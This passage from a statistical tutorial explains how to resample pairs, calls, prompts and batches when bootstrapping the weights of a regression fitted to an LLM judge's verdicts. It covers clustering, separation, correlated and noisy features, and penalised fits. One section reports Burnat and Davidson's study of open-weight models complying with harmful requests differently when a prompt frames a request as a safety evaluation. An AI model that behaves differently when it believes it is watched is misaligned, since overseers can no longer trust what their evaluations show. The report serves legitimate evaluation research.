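| Whole pairs with all five calls | 95.2% | 5.9 | 0.084 |
| Pairs, then five calls redrawn within each | 98.9% | 7.8 | 0.087 |
| Pairs, then one call from each | 100% | 12.7 | 0.100 |
| Pairs, each reduced to its majority label | 0% | 8.9 | Describes a different weight |

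Redrawing whole pairs already accounts for chance in the judge's repeated verdicts. A pair's five verdicts may by luck favour the first response more often or less often than its verdict probability would suggest. This luck adds to the differences between pairs, which the bootstrap captures.

If the team redraws the calls within each pair as well, it counts most of the call variance twice. As a share of the single-call variance, the total rises from ρ + (1−ρ)/k to

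ρ + (1−ρ)/k + (1−ρ)(k−1)/k²

Taking one call from each drawn pair makes the interval too wide for a different reason. Each draw has the noise of a single call per pair, but the estimate averages five, so the interval is as wide as if the team had made only one call per pair.

Majority labels fail because they estimate a different quantity. In Indeed's simulation, the majority of five calls is right about 88% of the time, so the interval extends about 4.5 points on either side of 88% and never reaches 70%. Coverage was 6.7% with three calls and 95.3% with two. The two-call coverage was that high only because Indeed broke ties at random, which makes the majority of two equivalent to a single call.

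A fitted weight has the same problem, though it is usually less severe. In the earlier example where the pairs' peculiarities have a standard deviation of 2, taking the majority of 11 calls raises the length weight from 0.50 to 0.63. If the standard error is about 0.10, the interval contains 0.50 only about 75% of the time. With four times as many pairs, that share falls to about 26%, because the interval narrows around 0.63.

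Indeed's simulation exaggerates the differences between the other schemes. It gives every input with the same true category the same chance of a correct answer, so ρ is only about 0.025 and nearly all the variance comes from the calls. With the team's ρ of 0.625, redrawing calls within pairs would give about 96% coverage, and taking one call from each pair would give about 98%.

The simulation also measures accuracy, a simple average, rather than regression weights, so the case for applying its main result to weights rests on theory. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, studied two models of clustered data, including one in which each cluster has its own random effect, much like the peculiarity u of a pair. Redrawing whole clusters gave consistent variance estimates under both models, meaning that the estimates approach the true variance as the data grow. Redrawing the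 residuals of a fitted model gave consistent estimates under the other model but not under the random-effect model.

Field and Welsh's theory covers averages and sums of squares, and Cameron and colleagues cover linear regression. The same reasoning applies to a logistic regression weight in a large sample, because its error is approximately a sum of independent contributions from the pairs, and resampling the pairs resamples those contributions.

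This argument holds only when there are many clusters. According to Indeed, the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance in Field and Welsh's work, which used far fewer clusters than Indeed did. For a simple average, the bootstrap estimate is (G−1)/G times what it should be, where G is the number of clusters, so it is too small by a tenth with 10 clusters but only by a thousandth with 1,000.

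### When the cluster is larger than a pair

The team could also pool its 5,000 verdicts and redraw them individually, as if each came from a different pair. The standard error would be 0.045, about half the correct value, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true weight only about 70% of the time. Indeed did not test this scheme, and its simulation would hardly have revealed the problem, because coverage would still have been about 94% with a ρ of 0.025.

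Cameron and colleagues list three things that make such understatement worse: larger clusters, features that are similar within a cluster, and errors that are similar within a cluster. For clusters of equal size m, ignoring the clusters makes the variance too small by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × r_x × r_e

where r_x is the correlation of the feature within clusters and r_e is the correlation of the leftovers. All five calls on a pair have exactly the same length difference, so r_x is 1. With r_e equal to ρ, the factor is 3.5, and multiplying 0.045 by its square root gives the correct 0.084.

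Even a whole pair can be too small a unit to resample, as the same formula shows. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts, ten pairs each. An ambiguous prompt may lead the judge to treat all ten in the same unexpected way. If pairs that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.3 in their length differences and 0.1 in their leftovers, the factor is 1.27 and the standard error rises from 0.084 to 0.094. The team should then redraw whole prompts, each with all its pairs and their calls.

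Pairs can also share a responding model. Some models write longer answers than others, so length differences may be highly correlated across pairs that involve the same models. If the correlation for length is 0.8, the factor is 1.72 and the standard error is 0.110. Cameron and colleagues describe the same mistake in economics, where some studies that follow US states over several years treat each state in each year as a separate cluster, when they should treat each state as one cluster.

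*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this choice using exchanges in which one model replied to another. In one comparison, which involved only five pairings of models, resampling the pairings and then the exchanges within each gave 95% intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling the exchanges as if they were independent.

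Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because five clusters are at the bottom of the range that worried Cameron and colleagues. Five pairings can produce only 126 different resamples. A team with so few responding models would do better to redraw prompts and limit its claim to those models. A team with many models and many prompts can redraw the two separately. It then multiplies the number of times a pair's prompt was drawn by the number of times each of the pair's models was drawn, and enters the pair that many times. This method tends to make the intervals somewhat too wide.

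Batching also creates larger clusters, because some teams save tokens by sending the judge many items at once, and one verdict can then affect the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one by one in a shared context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Li and Ding resampled whole batches to get a 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.9 points for the difference.

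The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others. For GPT-5.4-mini, strictness varied between batches with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-odds, and a one-standard-deviation shift can turn a 50% chance of acceptance into 75%. Position within the batch also mattered. In Li and Ding's model of Claude Haiku 4.5, equally good items have a 91% chance of acceptance in first position and 42% in second.

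Li and Ding's intervals apply to further batches of the same 30 proposals. If the team wants its weights to hold for new pairs, it should put each pair in only one batch, so that redrawing the batches also redraws the pairs. It would have 50 clusters with 20 pairs per batch, or 1,000 if it sent every pair in a separate call.

The bootstrap can fail when there are few batches. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality and tested for a difference at the 5% level. They used a logistic model that allowed for previous verdicts, first position and batch strictness, and resampled whole batches. The test wrongly found a difference in 18.2% of simulations with 30 batches, and in 6.0% to 8.2% with more batches.

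Resampling the right unit doesn't correct an estimate that measures the wrong quantity. In the same simulations, Li and Ding compared the two groups' raw acceptance rates, again resampling whole batches, and the false-positive rate rose from 18.1% with 30 batches to 54.9% with 150. Quality varied much more in one group than in the other. Because the logistic function is nonlinear, that difference in variation can give groups with equal average log-odds different acceptance rates. The acceptance rates really did differ, so these results count as false positives only because Li and Ding define quality in log-odds.

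Balanced presentation orders can leave even fewer clusters. A Williams square is a set of orders in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly after every other item. Resampling single batches would destroy this balance, so the cluster has to be the whole square. With 30 items, a square takes 30 batches, so 150 batches give only five clusters.

### Redrawing only the calls

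To find out how much the weights would change in another run on the same 1,000 pairs, the team keeps every pair exactly once in each draw and redraws only its calls:

1. For each pair, draw four of its five verdicts with replacement.
2. Enter the share that favours the first response, and give every pair the same total weight.
3. Refit, store the weights and repeat.

Drawing four verdicts instead of five corrects a small bias. Five observed verdicts vary less around their own average than around the pair's true verdict probability, so drawing five would make the variance a fifth too small. With k calls per pair, the team should draw k − 1 verdicts, so the method needs at least two calls.

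The team's stored weights should have a standard deviation of about 0.027. The difference between two complete runs on the same pairs would have a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.039, because both runs vary by chance.

Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that several benchmarks publish intervals of this kind, though readers use the scores for broader comparisons. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for other tasks and other versions of the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

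### What each interval covers

| What the team redraws | What stays the same | What the interval covers | Standard error of the length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls within each pair | Pairs, wording, judge | Another run on the same pairs | 0.027 |
| Pairs with all their calls | Wording, judge | New pairs from the same source | 0.084 |
| Prompts with all their pairs | Wording, judge, responding models | New prompts, answered by the same models | 0.094, in the example with 100 prompts |

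The middle row assumes that the pairs are a random sample from a larger source. If somebody picked them by hand, the interval shows how sensitive the weights are to that selection, as Indeed points out, but it doesn't apply to any wider population.

None of these intervals includes the variation that would come from rewording the judge's instructions, because the team used one wording throughout and every redrawn set uses it too. When Yagubyan switched to a second prompt, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

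Messing shows that more data makes this omission worse. The test used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Three judges scored each comparison with five wordings, and the intervals were meant to cover the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. Intervals based on a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because they had narrowed around that combination's average, which differed from the average of all 15.

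The same would happen to a fitted weight. Suppose the length weight varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the team uses one wording, its 95% interval will contain the average weight over all wordings about 84% of the time with 1,000 pairs and 46% of the time with 10,000.

The remedy is to use several wordings. In Messing's variance formula, each source of variation is divided by the number of levels that the design averages over. For one judge and V wordings, a simplified version for a weight is

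Var(ŵ) ≈ (variance from the bootstrap over pairs) + (variance between wordings) / V

The team already makes five calls per pair, so it can give each call a different wording without making more calls. The standard error for the average over all wordings then falls from √(0.0070 + 0.0064), or 0.116, to √(0.0070 + 0.0064/5), or 0.091.

To estimate the variance between wordings, the team can fit the length weight separately for each of the five wordings. The weights will differ partly by chance, because each uses only one call per pair. This chance variation alone has a standard deviation of 0.061, the rerun figure for a single call. If the five weights have a standard deviation of 0.10, subtracting the variances and taking the square root leaves 0.08 for the wordings themselves. An estimate from five wordings is rough, with an error of about a third, so the team should also publish the five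 weights.

The wordings must all ask for the same judgment in the same format. One of the five prompts that Messing wrote for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt, and the other four accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Keeping it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

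Adding judges can help more than adding wordings. In Messing's test on 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from the wordings affecting judges differently. Wording alone and repeated calls each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

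These percentages may not hold for fitted weights. A strict judge lowers the average safety score, but when it compares two responses, its strictness applies to both and largely cancels out. A weight reflects how much a feature such as length affects the verdict, and Messing did not measure whether the judge or the wording changes that.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B as a judge on 40 items, with 48 wordings, at several temperatures. They combined every wording with both presentation orders and called the judge four times on each combination. This design splits the total disagreement between verdicts into four parts: wording, order, their interaction, and chance variation between calls.

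| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 |

At temperature 0, repeated calls nearly always agreed, but wording and order mattered much more than at temperature 1. If a single-token judge gives the first response a 60% chance under one wording and 40% under another at temperature 1, the two wordings will produce opposite verdicts at temperature 0. A team that resampled only the repeated calls at temperature 0 would get a very narrow interval, even though its weights could depend most on the wording at that temperature. Feng and colleagues confirmed the increase in wording's effect on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings, though the increase was smaller for Gemma4-31B.

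Their comparison of two judges' sensitivity to wording shows how the choice of interval can change a conclusion. On 50 items, Qwen3.6 scored 0.0125 lower than Gemma-3. The interval for repeated calls on those items (−0.0207 to −0.0044) excludes zero, but the interval for new items (−0.0256 to 0.0005) just includes it.

If the team randomized the presentation order for each pair, resampling the pairs also accounts for variation from that randomization. If the longer response always came first, resampling can't show what would happen in the opposite order. The team can instead show the judge every pair in both orders and keep all the verdicts on a pair together when resampling. Adding the product of length and order to the regression then tests whether the weight on length depends on the order.

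New versions of the judge are harder to allow for, because the current version is not a random draw from a population of versions. Messing's model treats the judge as a fixed choice for a similar reason. When a provider releases an update, the team has to run the old and new versions on the same pairs, resample those pairs for both, and compute an interval for the change in each weight. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the team can use its stored verdicts, provided it runs the new version on the same pairs with the same wording and orders.

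## When bootstrap intervals for weights mislead

Redrawing whole pairs gives the team a good interval for its length weight because length differs in nearly every pair, the model has only a dozen features, and a word count measures length exactly. Without these conditions, a bootstrap interval can be far too wide, or narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### Separation

Suppose that in 12 of the team's 1,000 pairs, exactly one of the two responses refuses to answer. The judge, called once per pair, picks the other response in 11 of the 12. If the responses are otherwise evenly matched, the weight on refusal is log(1/11), or −2.4. But 37% of bootstrap resamples leave out the one pair in which the refusal won. In those resamples the refusal always loses, so a more negative weight always fits the verdicts better and the best weight is minus infinity, a problem statisticians call separation.

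When the best-fitting weight is infinite, the software stops after a fixed number of steps and returns a finite weight such as −15 with a very large standard error, or it warns that the fit did not converge. The standard deviation of the stored weights then depends mainly on when the software stopped.

Separation is likely when a feature is rare or when the judge almost always agrees with it. In the baby-name comparisons by Blumer and colleagues, the two names differed in their share of the letters Q, X and V in only about 12 of the 200 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose the name with the larger share 97% of the time. If all the exceptions came from one pair, more than a third of resamples would omit that pair and so contain no exceptions. Repeated calls to the judge help only if its verdicts vary, because one verdict against a feature is enough to stop that feature from separating the data by itself.

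Some analysts discard the resamples that fail. *SLOE* (2021), which compares intervals for logistic regression with many features, does so when it computes median bootstrap predictions. For a weight, this removes the most extreme draws and makes the interval too short on the side where those draws fall. The team should at least report how many resamples failed.

A better remedy is a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(w), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed verdicts, the fit maximises

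ℓ(w) + ½ log det I(w), where I(w) = Σᵢ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The matrix I(w) measures how much information the pairs carry about the weights. As the refusal weight approaches minus infinity, πᵢ(1−πᵢ) approaches zero for every pair with a refusal. The determinant of I(w) therefore approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, which stops the weight from growing in magnitude.

In the refusal example, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a win and half a loss. The weight for 11 losses in 12 becomes log(1.5/11.5), or −2.0, and the weight for 12 losses in 12 becomes log(0.5/12.5), or −3.2. For features that differ in hundreds of pairs, the penalty makes almost no difference.

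Firth's penalty keeps every bootstrap refit finite, but with only a dozen informative pairs the fitted weights still cluster around a few values. A safer interval for such a feature contains every weight whose penalised log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If the response that refuses loses all 12 pairs, this interval runs from −8.1 to −1.2, so refusals hurt a response, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the team has several judge calls per pair, it should enter the share of verdicts each pair's response won and give each pair a total weight of one. Entering each verdict as a separate row would weaken the penalty and make the interval too narrow.

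### A bootstrap with 20 items

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests whether models respond differently when a prompt presents a request as part of a safety evaluation. Burnat and Davidson wrote 20 requests, each in two paraphrases, and combined them with three framings (evaluation, live use and neutral). Two versions of the OLMo-3 model, from before and after instruction training, answered every combination seven times, which gave 84 responses per request. A language model then labelled each response, and a logistic regression predicted which ones complied with a harmful request. The regression's coefficients describe prompt framings rather than differences between two responses, but the bootstrap works the same way.

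One coefficient measured how much training changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful compliance. It was −0.99, with p = 0.025 using standard errors clustered by request. A studentised bootstrap over the 20 requests gave p = 0.18, yet the coefficient was negative in 99.5% of the resamples, with a median of −1.07.

Burnat and Davidson blame the higher p-value on resamples with very few harmful responses, where the standard errors became unstable. The trained model gave only 48 harmful responses out of 840, and 29 of them came from one request. A resample of 20 requests omits that request 36% of the time. The refit failed in 26 of the 1,000 resamples, and in a quarter of the rest the standard error was above 0.73, compared with a median of 0.42.

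But large standard errors can't fully explain this, because a larger SE* makes t* smaller. The extreme values of t* must come from resamples where the standard error was too small or the coefficient was far from −0.99. The two methods nearly agreed for refusals, which were much more common (p = 0.050 and 0.062 for the corresponding coefficient).

Burnat and Davidson treat 0.025 as their main result. This figure is probably too optimistic, because Cameron and colleagues found that standard tests with 5 to 30 clusters can reject a true hypothesis twice as often as they should. But the 0.18 depends on standard errors that broke down. The consistent sign is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every resample draws from the same 20 requests. Adding requests that sometimes produce harmful responses would help answer the question more than any choice of interval.

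### Correlated features

Suppose length and detail have a correlation of 0.9 across the team's pairs. Each predicts 81% of the other's variance, so the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard errors are 2.3 times as large, which with 1,000 pairs and v = 0.2 means 0.16 instead of 0.07.

If the fitted weights are 0.30 for length and 0.20 for detail, their 95% intervals run from −0.02 to 0.62 and from −0.12 to 0.52. When one weight comes out too high, the other usually comes out too low, so their sum is much more certain. The sum is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.07 and an interval from 0.36 to 0.64. This is evidence that at least one of the features matters, even though both separate intervals include zero.

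Another 1,000 pairs could easily give 0.05 for length and 0.45 for detail. The two sets of weights would lead to different conclusions about the judge, yet for a typical pair their predicted probabilities differ by less than three percentage points. Checking how well the model predicts new verdicts therefore won't reveal the problem, but plotting the length weight against the detail weight across bootstrap draws will, because the points fall close to a downward-sloping line.

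The individual intervals are correct here, but the data can barely determine the separate weights for length and detail. The team should also report the sum of the two weights, computed within each bootstrap draw. For standardised features, this sum is the change in log-odds when length and detail both rise by one standard deviation. It is best to choose which weights to group before seeing their values, and to publish the separate weights too, since a sum can hide that a judge rewards detail but penalises length.

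To separate the two weights, the team needs different pairs or many more of them. At the same correlation, it would take about 5,300 pairs to bring the standard errors back to 0.07. If the team instead collects pairs in which length and detail often diverge, so that the correlation falls to 0.5, the variance inflation factor is only 1.3.

For each feature, Blumer and colleagues report a regression weight and the raw share of comparisons won by the item with more of that feature. The raw share can be larger or smaller than the weight implies, because it includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature and because unrelated preferences pull it towards 50%.

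The two approaches can even lead to opposite conclusions about a preference. When five models chose between numbers below 1,000, multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of their comparisons, depending on the model. Blumer and colleagues then built new pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others. In those pairs, multiples of 10 won 81% to 85% of the time. The models tended to choose primes and numbers with high digit sums, but numbers that end in zero are never prime and tend to have low digit sums. The raw share therefore probably hid a preference for round numbers.

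Across all features, the regression's predictions correlated with the win rates at 0.94 in the new number pairs and 0.88 in the new name pairs, with average errors of 5 and 8 percentage points respectively. This is good evidence that the weights describe more than coincidental patterns in the original pairs. But matched pairs cannot isolate every feature. Two numbers that match on divisibility by 2 and by 5 must also match on divisibility by 10, so no pair can vary only divisibility by 10.

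The team can publish raw win rates beside the weights and build matched pairs for any feature where the two indicate opposite effects. For text, a matched pair might be a response and a version that a writer has lengthened without adding detail.

### Too many features for the number of pairs

Sur and Candès (2018) showed in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that logistic regression inflates weights even with the five or ten observations per feature that textbooks often treat as enough. In their theory, which simulations closely matched, the average inflation is a factor of 1.17 with ten observations per feature and 1.50 with five. With so few observations per weight, the model fits some of the noise in the outcomes, which pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

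The weights also vary more than the usual formula predicts. With 4,000 observations and 800 features, weights whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, instead of the predicted 2.66. Such features came out as significant 10.8% of the time in a standard test at the 5% level.

Sur and Candès used a strong signal, with about 95% of the true probabilities spread between 1% and 99%. Inflation is smaller when the features predict less. With the team's dozen features and 1,000 pairs, it would be about 2% at most even for a signal that strong, but with 100 features it would be a real problem. Making more calls on the same pairs helps little, because ten verdicts on one of the team's pairs carry only about as much information as 1.5 independent verdicts.

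The bootstrap makes the inflation worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the original distinct pairs, so its ratio of features to distinct pairs is 1.58 times as high. Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, simulated 4,000 observations with 400 features and followed one weight with a true value of 4.78. They compared the distribution of its estimates over 10,000 simulated data sets with the distributions that several bootstraps produced from one of those data sets.

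| Source of the weights | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual estimates over 10,000 data sets | 5.56 | 1.34 |
| Pairs bootstrap | 8.63 | 1.71 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 8.68 | 1.55 |
| Resized bootstrap | 5.54 | 1.39 |

The pairs bootstrap redraws observations, as the team does. Its draws are too spread out, but the extra width doesn't make up for the shift. If the draws follow a bell curve, a percentile interval would run from about 5.3 to 12.0 and miss the true weight.

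The parametric bootstrap keeps the features fixed and draws new outcomes from the fitted model. It fails because the fitted weights are inflated, so the simulated data have a stronger signal than the real data. Zhao and Candès propose a resized bootstrap, which first shrinks the weights until the simulated signal matches an estimate of the real one. It then refits the model to the simulated data and measures the inflation and standard deviation of the new weights. The interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 times that standard deviation, with both ends divided by the inflation factor.

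This correction assumes that the logistic model is right and that the outcomes are independent given the features. A judge's repeated verdicts on a pair aren't independent in this sense, because they are all affected by traits of that pair that the features don't capture. The team could apply the method to one call per pair, but cutting the number of features is simpler.

Weights in ordinary linear regression are not inflated this way, but resampling still gets their spread wrong. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, found that the pairs bootstrap overestimated the variance by a factor of about 1.3 with 0.3 features per observation. At 0.5, its intervals were 80% too wide. Intervals from the residual bootstrap, which keeps the features and redraws the model's errors, were too narrow. Its 95% intervals missed the true weight 10% to 15% of the time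 at a ratio of 0.3 and about 20% at 0.5. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) reports the same pattern at 0.3. El Karoui and Purdom also tried more elaborate intervals, including bias-corrected ones, and found them erratic, so switching to BCa is unlikely to help.

Too many features also bring separation back. Even if no feature is related to the verdicts, a logistic fit typically has no finite solution once the number of features exceeds half the number of observations. A set of 320 features would be below the limit of 500 for the team's 1,000 pairs, but just above the limit of 316 for a resample with about 632 distinct pairs.

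An easy check is to compare the average of the bootstrap draws with the original weights. If the draws are consistently farther from zero, the model has too many features for the data. Another sign of this problem is that weights fitted to random halves of the pairs are larger on average than those fitted to the full set.

### Penalised weights

When a model has many features, researchers usually penalize large weights, as *JudgeProfile* does for its 87 features. Ridge regression subtracts (λ/2)Σw² from the log-likelihood, and the lasso subtracts λΣ|w|. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero, and the lasso sets some to exactly zero.

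Suppose length doesn't overlap with the other features, and the team's 1,000 pairs give length an unpenalised weight of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.07. Ridge multiplies the weight by roughly Nv/(Nv + λ). With Nv = 200 and λ = 100, the weight shrinks to 0.33 and the standard error to 0.047. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.24 to 0.43, which is narrower than the unpenalised interval but excludes 0.50. If 0.50 is the true weight, only about 6% of such intervals will contain it.

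The bias from a ridge penalty is harder to notice when features are correlated. If the true weights are 0.45 for length and 0.05 for detail, and the features have a correlation of 0.9, the same penalty gives weights of about 0.23 and 0.16. It also reduces the standard error of each weight from 0.16 to 0.04. The bootstrap draws are similar because the penalty pulls the weights toward an even split, not because the data support one.

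Refitting with several values of λ shows how much the weights depend on the penalty. If the team wants to interpret the weights, it can use half the pairs to choose the features and the other half to fit them without a penalty. This makes the estimates less precise, but the intervals then describe unshrunken weights. A penalty also can't compensate for a shortage of pairs. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) shows that resampling is reliable for ridge and logistic regression only with enough observations per feature. With fewer observations than features, resampling remains inconsistent even with the best possible penalty.

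The lasso has a further problem with weights near zero. For a feature that doesn't overlap with the rest, the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of the unpenalised weight and returns zero if nothing is left. Suppose this amount is one standard error, 0.07, and the true weight is zero. In repeated studies, the lasso would return zero 68% of the time. But the team has only one data set, in which the unpenalised weight might be 0.10 by chance. The bootstrap draws would then scatter around 0.10, and the lasso would set only about 33% of them to zero.

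Collecting more pairs doesn't fix this. The chance deviation and the standard error shrink together, so an estimate 1.4 standard errors from zero is no more unusual in a large sample than in a small one. If the penalty shrinks at the same rate, the bootstrap keeps giving the wrong share of zeros. Having many bootstrap draws at exactly zero, or an interval that ends there, is a sign of the problem. One fix is to set small weights to zero before simulating new data, but the result depends on the cutoff for "small".

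Some researchers instead report selection frequencies, the share of resamples in which the lasso keeps each feature. In the same example, the lasso would keep an irrelevant feature in 32% of new studies but in an average of 48% of bootstrap resamples, because resampling adds random variation to that already in the original sample. For correlated features, selection frequencies can be misleadingly low. If the lasso keeps length in half the resamples and detail in the other half, each looks doubtful even though the lasso always keeps one of them. A high frequency doesn't imply a large effect, because with enough pairs the lasso will nearly always keep a feature whose true weight is tiny but not zero.

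Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, turns these frequencies into a rule with a guarantee. The team repeatedly draws a random half of its pairs without replacement, runs the lasso on each half, and keeps the features that appear in at least a share τ of them. The expected number of irrelevant features among those it keeps is then at most

q² / ((2τ − 1) × M)

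where M is the number of candidate features and q is the average number that the lasso selects per half. With 40 candidates, an average of four selected and τ = 0.9, the limit is 0.5.

The guarantee assumes that the irrelevant features are interchangeable and that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. Interchangeability is doubtful if the irrelevant features include both sentence count, which is strongly correlated with length, and a feature that is correlated with nothing else. The method also isn't guaranteed to find every relevant feature, and it doesn't give the size of a weight or an interval.

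### Noise in the features

Software can count words exactly, but researchers often ask a language model to score features such as correctness or tone. Random errors in a feature's scores weaken their correlation with the verdicts, which shrinks the feature's weight. The weights of other features that correlate with its true value then include part of its effect.

Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 1 and ignores length, and correctness and length have a correlation of 0.5. A language model scores correctness with a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variance in the measured differences reflects true differences in correctness. Fitting the judge's verdicts to these scores would give a weight of about 0.50 for correctness (per standard deviation of true correctness) and 0.22 for length. With 1,000 pairs, the bootstrap interval for length would run from about 0.07 to 0.37,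 so the judge would appear to favour long responses. With 10,000 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 0.17 to 0.27 and still exclude the true weight of zero.

Resampling can't correct this because each redrawn pair keeps its noisy score. The noise is as strong in every draw as in the original data, so the weights fitted to the draws all centre on the wrong value.

The relevant reliability is that of the difference between two responses' scores, which can be much lower than the reliability of a single score. If single scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the two responses' scores correlate at 0.5, the difference has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. When both responses are good, much of the measured difference between them is noise.

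The team can estimate this reliability by scoring every response twice, in separate calls, and correlating the two sets of differences. Averaging several scores per response reduces the noise. Four scores would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.86, bringing the correctness weight up to about 0.80 and the length weight down to 0.09. Statistical corrections can remove more of the bias. One method, simulation-extrapolation, adds noise to the scores in several steps, records how the weights change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The team has to repeat any such correction in every bootstrap draw, because the estimated reliability is uncertain.

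Repeated scoring reveals only random errors. Burnat and Davidson had two language models label 5,040 responses for harmfulness, and agreement between them (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.24 to 0.42 across the six models that wrote the responses. One labelled a response harmful only if it helped with the request, while the other, Llama-Guard-3-8B, could also flag a refusal that mentioned dangerous content. Llama-Guard also labelled 45% of empty responses unsafe, apparently because of the request, and Burnat and Davidson overrode those labels. Asking either model to label the responses again would not have revealed that the two were measuring different things.

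Errors that the scorer shares with the judge can inflate a weight instead of shrinking it. If the same model scores correctness and picks the winner, a persuasive mistake can raise both an answer's correctness score and its chance of winning, so the fitted weight will overstate how much correctness affects the verdict. The team should use a different model to score the features and check a random sample of the scores against human labels.

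## How stable published weights have proved

The most direct way to check whether weights are stable is to fit them on two different sets of pairs and compare the results. Cao and colleagues did this for 19 judges in September 2026, using 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources of conversations, summaries and benchmark questions.

Each judge first gave an overall verdict on every pair. In separate calls, it then judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, warmth or verbosity. It answered each attribute question twice, once in each presentation order. A feature equals +1 if both answers named the first response, −1 if both named the second, and 0 otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the responses hardly differ or that the judge's answer changed when the order was swapped.

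Cao and colleagues left the two smallest of their 21 judges out of the main fits because those two chose the second position about 80% of the time on the attribute questions. For each of the other 19, a logistic regression predicted the judge's overall verdicts from its own 87 features. On average, it predicted about 82% of them correctly in cross-validation. The fit included a small ridge penalty (λ = 1), which makes almost no difference with 50,013 pairs but could shrink a rare feature's weight by a tenth or more with a few hundred.

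### Correlating two halves

Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the pairs and correlated the two lists of 87 weights. This split-half reliability ranged from 0.837 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.973 for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

These figures understate the stability of the published weights, which were fitted to all the pairs. The usual adjustment is the Spearman–Brown correction, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 to estimate the reliability of a whole psychological test from its two halves.

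Suppose the true weights have variance T across the 87 features, and fitting on half the pairs adds sampling error with an average variance of E. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the two lists have only the true weights in common. Their correlation is

r = T / (T + E)

Fitting on all the pairs cuts the error variance to E/2. The reliability of the full fit is therefore

R = T / (T + E/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

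With n times as many pairs instead of twice as many, the same argument gives

Rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correction raises 0.837 to 0.911 and 0.973 to 0.986, and the average over the 19 judges is 0.95. The corrected value, R, is the correlation to expect between the published weights and weights fitted to another 50,013 pairs of the same kind. The correlation with the true weights is the square root of R, which is higher.

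Like the intraclass correlation, this reliability rises when the true values are more spread out. Suppose the team's twelve weights each have a standard error of 0.10, and the true weights average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The reliability is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.01), or 0.86. If correctness had a weight of 2 with the same standard error, the reliability would rise to about 0.97, although the other eleven weights would be no more certain. A few large weights probably raise the correlations here too. The weight on harmfulness averages −5.7 and the weight on correctness 4.3, relative to a judge's mean absolute weight.

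### Simulating judges with identical weights

Between two different judges, the weights correlate at 0.609 on average. Sampling error would keep this correlation below 1 even if every judge had the same true weights. To find out how far below, Cao and colleagues simulated that case:

1. Average the 19 judges' fitted weights, and treat the result as the true weights of every judge.
2. Use these weights and each judge's own features to simulate its verdicts.
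3. Refit the weights to the simulated verdicts and correlate them between judges.
4. Repeat the simulation 20 times.

| Correlation between judges' weights | Observed | Simulated with identical true weights | Observed ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the weights themselves | 0.609 | 0.944 | 0.645 |
| Of their ranks | 0.462 | 0.847 | 0.545 |

Two judges with the same true weights should agree about as well as two fits to one judge, and the simulated 0.944 is close to the average corrected reliability of 0.95.

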